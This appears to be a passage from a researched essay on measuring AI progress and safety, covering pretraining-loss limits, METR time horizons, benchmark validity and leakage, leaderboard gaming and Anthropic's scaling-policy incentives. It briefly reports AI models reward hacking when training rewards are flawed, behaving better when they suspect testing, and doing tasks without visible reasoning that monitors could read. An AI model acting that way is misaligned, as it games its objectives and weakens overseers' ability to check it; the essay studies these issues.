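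Companies also can't yet compare their figures. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, the one that divides it into 1,250 tokens has an average loss of 0.8, while the one that divides it into 2,000 has an average of 0.5. An evaluator can solve this fairly easily by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party would also have little trouble preparing a shared text for testing every company's models.

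### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), praising Pachocki for publishing the data and releasing Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the post, describes the drawbacks and gives the figures.

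The most obvious drawback of loss is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. To show this, Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale where higher scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
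| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses are not on the same scale, but models from the same company can be compared. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress in that period came after pretraining.

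Loss seems to track capability better in more recent models. 机器之心 gives the loss and capability of seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, and the two rankings match except that two adjacent models swap places. Kaplan's examples come mostly from when developers were learning to use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. They suggest that loss works reasonably well while training methods stay similar, and fails when someone finds a new one. That is a serious weakness in a safety limit, because new methods are also likely to produce surprises.

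Kaplan's next objection applies Goodhart's law. In most of the cases earlier in this history, people wanted a number to look good. Under a limit on loss, developers would want their models to look worse at predicting text than they are. They could do this by changing how they finish pretraining or adding other training objectives, without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a worse figure would do them almost no commercial harm. To get a lower capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors would have a better chance of catching the lie.

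Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a company builds a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases might have no clear answer. A company that stops training its models to predict the next token may be evading the limit, or may have found a better method.

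Most worryingly, the limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, just as Holmström and Milgrom's worker shifts effort to the task that pays. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what its developers wanted.

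Kaplan offers some evidence that stronger pretraining is safer. Anthropic put four models through the later stages of training at about the same time and scored them for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and the evidence is weak because there are only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested, which could have made it behave better.

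There is also a risk in the other direction. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. The published figures don't show which risk is greater, and neither company is neutral about a rule that would bind it.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. Besides gaming, they worry about an "overhang", in which companies would go on discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use, and progress could jump if the limit were lifted or someone broke it. They think the time gained would probably be worth it. They see the neglect of reinforcement learning as a reason to add further limits later, not to reject this one. That is a fair answer to the claim that loss is incomplete,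 but a weaker one to the claim that the limit would push companies towards riskier training, unless the further limits came quickly.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far humans remain involved. Someone would still have to decide what to do when these measures conflict, as Ridgway said of Drucker's eight areas. Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period, in which a company waits some days after training a new model before using it for research on AI capabilities. An inspector could enforce this by checking dates against an honest record of how the company used the model, without knowing how capable it was.

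### Measuring the companies

Some of the measures Kaplan wants are about how a company works rather than what a model can do. Anthropic had already published three of these in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems, and how it divides its computing power. The first attracted the most attention. Anthropic said that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

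These measures are closer to what people fear, that AI will soon improve itself faster than anyone can supervise. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. But these measures depend heavily on definitions. Whether Claude "led" a project or only wrote most of the code under human direction is a matter of judgement, and a company facing a limit of 30% would have a reason to count less of the work as led by AI.

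Compute is easier to count, though people must still decide what each computation was for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI by limiting the share of computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of computing power goes to serving customers. Companies would log the purpose and chip time of every job. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

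All of this requires outsiders who can check the figures. Anthropic has said it will give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. In an early test in November, METR reported on about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

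METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts access and free use of models from the companies. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its figures.

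## What do AI scores leave out, and what happens when they become targets?

Outsiders who can check a company's figures still need to know what those figures measure. A law firm that uses an exam score to judge how a chatbot will handle real cases is relying on the exam's construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people say it measures. The "construct" is a quality nobody can observe directly, such as legal reasoning, honesty or safety. A test has low construct validity if it leaves out much of that quality, or if something else, such as having seen the questions before, also raises the score.

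### Tests that miss what they name

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, collected about 100 critical studies published between 2014 and 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. It sorts the criticisms into nine groups, including weak construct validity, poor documentation and gaming. One of the studies found that scores on safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. This matters to European regulators because, under the AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. But Eriksson and colleagues searched for criticism, starting from well-cited papers and following their citations, so their review can't show how common each fault is.

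Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 170 (81%) test only for risks that researchers already understand, often with a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 look for new examples of familiar risks, and only two could reveal a kind of failure that nobody had foreseen.

They also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) mainly report how often a model passes or fails. On such a test, a rude answer and a working recipe for poison can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their severity thresholds.

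Even as a count of failures, a pass rate can mislead, because users don't make every kind of dangerous request equally often. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

In one benchmark, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests involving self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 0.14% concerned hate or toxicity. Multiplying these shares by the rates at which the model failed to refuse gives about 11 unrefused requests per million queries for self-harm and 69 per million for hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference. These estimates are a better guide to how often something goes wrong than the refusal rates alone. They still leave out how much harm each answer does, and ordinary users' queries are a poor guide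 to what a determined attacker would try.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Capability ought to be easier to test than safety, since a computer program either works or doesn't. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In its simple form, the calculation fits a curve like this to the results:

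chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and later moved to a larger set of tasks (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and models could soon complete tasks of that length (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model solved most of the tasks, leaving too few failures for METR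 to tell at what task length it would fail half the time.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 that a single benchmark, GPQA, cost $100,000. To measure how long a week-long task takes, someone has to pay an expert, and preferably several, to work on it for a week.

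METR released a new version in November 2026 in the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

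METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With only a few tasks of this kind, it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at them. METR's Matt Putz called them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

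In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Readers who treat every doubling as an equal step will misjudge how fast models improved.

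*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons with the work AI does inside companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates derived from benchmark scores and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap may come from which tasks employees choose to give AI, and the longer figures are extrapolations, not METR's measurements of those models. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The horizon seems to be a reasonable measure of success on well-specified tasks with checkable answers, but a poor measure of how much of a job AI can do.

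### When developers aim at the score

A valid test can become invalid once developers care about the result. The simplest way is leakage, in which test questions end up in the text that a model learns from. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. It will score 100% on that fifth and 60% on the rest, or 68% overall. This can happen without cheating, since developers train on enormous amounts of text from the internet. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data by accident. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco use this case in their Issues in Science and Technology essay on the "measurement trap" to argue that gains on public leaderboards have become hard to interpret.

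Other gains come from choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, rates models by asking users to vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Arena let a few large companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

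Choosing the highest score from 27 versions of a model raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If chance variation in the votes gives each rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so a company that picks the top scorer also tends to pick a better model. A rival that is allowed to submit only one version gets neither benefit.

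The large companies also got more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared less than a third. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement, because the prompts come from real users. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and began the study after one of them seemed to appear too rarely. They disclosed this, and their main recommendation, that Arena publish every score, is sensible regardless of their conflict of interest.

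Some models can also recognise that someone is testing them, and may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use.

### Thresholds a company would rather not reach

As with a limit on pretraining loss, a company may want its model to look less capable in tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to rest on commitments of the form "if a model has this capability, we must have these protections in place". GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy's third version, wrote about these "wrong incentives" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky,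 2026).

This is the kind of pressure Campbell described, except that Anthropic had set the rule for itself. An admission from inside the company is good evidence that the incentive existed, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ever misjudged a model because of it.

The incentive matters most where the tests leave a lot to judgement, as they did by early 2026. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had already reached the top of most of the tests for this. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. They knew the work better than any outsider, but their employer would have been worse off with a different answer.

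A later threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", is numerical. Anthropic reaches it when its models' capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's assessment of the company, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic and Cotra could disagree because someone still has to estimate the earlier rate, the current rate and the cause.

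In the third version of the policy, Anthropic keeps a table of thresholds and matching protections, but offers it as a recommendation for the whole industry, alongside its own plans. Its main reason for the change was that if one developer held back alone, less careful ones could take the lead. Some readers of Karnofsky's post replied that the old commitment to pause was the whole point of the policy, and that people had relied on it. Karnofsky answered that a new kind of risk framework was always likely to change dramatically. The revision makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous because the admission now commits the company to less.

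### What the tests leave out

Most AI tests take place before release, but most of the harm and benefit comes afterwards. Gasser and colleagues summarise a March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI systems in use. The report found that tests before release had become fairly sophisticated, but that monitoring afterwards lacked proven methods and even a common vocabulary. It divides monitoring into six parts: whether the system works, how it runs day to day, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects.

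Better tests before release would not fill this gap. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) gives the example of software that advises doctors on treatment. A benchmark can show that the software identifies the right patients, and an audit can show that it works as designed. Neither can show whether patients recover sooner, because that also depends on whether doctors follow the advice and how the software fits into their work. To find out, a hospital would have to compare patients treated with and without the software, ideally by assigning it at random.

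A tool's average accuracy can also look good while the tool does badly for one group. If it is right for 97% of nine-tenths of the applicants and for 77% of the remaining tenth, its overall accuracy is 95%. A buyer who sees only the 95% has no reason to ask about the smaller group. Ho and colleagues find a similar omission in the plans of the US Social Security Administration. The agency aims to cut the time it takes to process a disability claim to 215 days, partly through automation, and it tracks its total overpayments and underpayments. But its plan contains little about how often the automated tools make mistakes, or whose claims they get wrong. This resembles the English hospitals that cut waiting times for new patients while follow-up appointments were delayed, except that nobody has yet shown that claimants were harmed.

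These gaps partly reflect who chooses the measures. A law school with its own experts on AI governance nearly signed an AI product licence that prohibited any "test or review" of the product. The school had the clause removed at the last minute, and Ho and colleagues suggest that it may have been the seller's standard wording. If so, less expert customers have probably agreed to it.

A 1993 law requires American federal agencies to set goals, measure results and report on them. Once budgets depended on the results, agencies learned to set goals they knew they could meet. An AI developer that designs its own safety tests has a similar incentive to choose tests it knows it can pass, and it has more money at stake.

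### Do the proposed remedies work?

Gasser and colleagues recommend replacing a single score with several measures that constrain one another. For hiring software, they suggest measuring how well it picks suitable candidates, whether it selects from different groups at equal rates, and whether it performs as well on new kinds of applicants. This makes some kinds of gaming harder. For example, if the Social Security Administration also checked a random sample of decisions for accuracy, it would notice if staff were meeting the 215-day target by deciding carelessly. The accuracy check helps because the shortcut that helps staff meet the target makes accuracy worse. Even five measures would not give this protection if a model could improve all of them by memorising test questions.

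Ridgway's 1956 objection that someone must decide how much each measure counts still applies. Even with the accuracy check, the agency would have to decide whether to accept one more wrong decision in a hundred in exchange for deciding claims ten days sooner. A regulator could avoid explicit weights by requiring a pass on every measure, but choosing the pass marks would still involve the same judgment. Statistics can help only when the measures all reflect roughly the same thing. In that case, it is reasonable to combine many benchmarks into one capability scale with a statistical model, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does. But data cannot show how much accuracy to give up for fairness, because that depends on what people value.

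Gasser and colleagues say they want to discipline judgement, and don't claim to remove it. If that is the aim, several measures are an improvement on a composite score, because they show the trade-off to whoever has to make it, while few readers of a composite will look at its weights.

They also propose expiry dates, after which a benchmark would no longer count unless someone had shown that it still worked. Warning signs would include a sudden rush of near-perfect scores, or rising scores without better results in practice. If a test expires before anyone has built a better one, something like Anthropic's survey of 16 employees may fill the gap. An expiry date therefore needs a budget for the replacement. Regular replacement also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

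Evaluators independent of developers have less reason to flatter them, but that independence isn't enough. Chatbot Arena began as an academic project, and Singh and colleagues think its unequal rules may have resulted from a series of concessions to large companies. Government testers depend on politicians. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and turned it towards competitiveness and national security. NIST had just piloted a broader kind of evaluation, in which 51 people tried to break seven AI applications and 19 others used them normally. Ho, Martin and Tagal found no public evidence that it would continue. As Gasser and colleagues suggest, using several evaluators with different funders is safer than relying on any one of them.

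Their last proposal is to review how an organisation makes decisions as well as its scores. A social media company, for example, would regularly meet engineers, outside researchers and users to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. This could catch problems that no existing measure covers. It could also turn into paperwork, as happened at some agencies under the 1993 law. A review is only useful if the reviewers can see real cases and make the organisation change something.

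### When a flawed measure is better than none

Gasser and colleagues go too far in treating the decay of measures as inevitable. They write that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. That is true if developers train on the test or something very like it, but much less true of a private test that they never see and that no rule rewards them for passing.

A measure can also get the level wrong and still track the trend well enough to be useful. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If all the horizons are off by the same factor, the ratios between them stay the same. METR may have hired stronger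 people for the harder tasks, which would affect the trend, and the analysis could not rule this out.

A government can therefore use METR's horizons to judge whether AI is improving fast. A rule that stopped any model with a horizon above 20 hours would be much harder to defend, because with an error of that size, a model measured at 20 hours could have a true horizon of about 9 hours or 46.

Even a noisy measure can help forecasters correct their predictions. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40. Within weeks, the rough 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 convinced Cotra that this forecast was too low, and by November the leading models were completing tasks about a working week long. Without METR's figures, Cotra would have had to rely more on impressions and on what the companies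 chose to announce.

A flawed measure can be worse than none if people trust it so much that they stop checking for themselves. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic tool because of its benchmark score instead of running a trial. It would then know less about how well the tool works for its patients than if there had been no score and it had run the trial.
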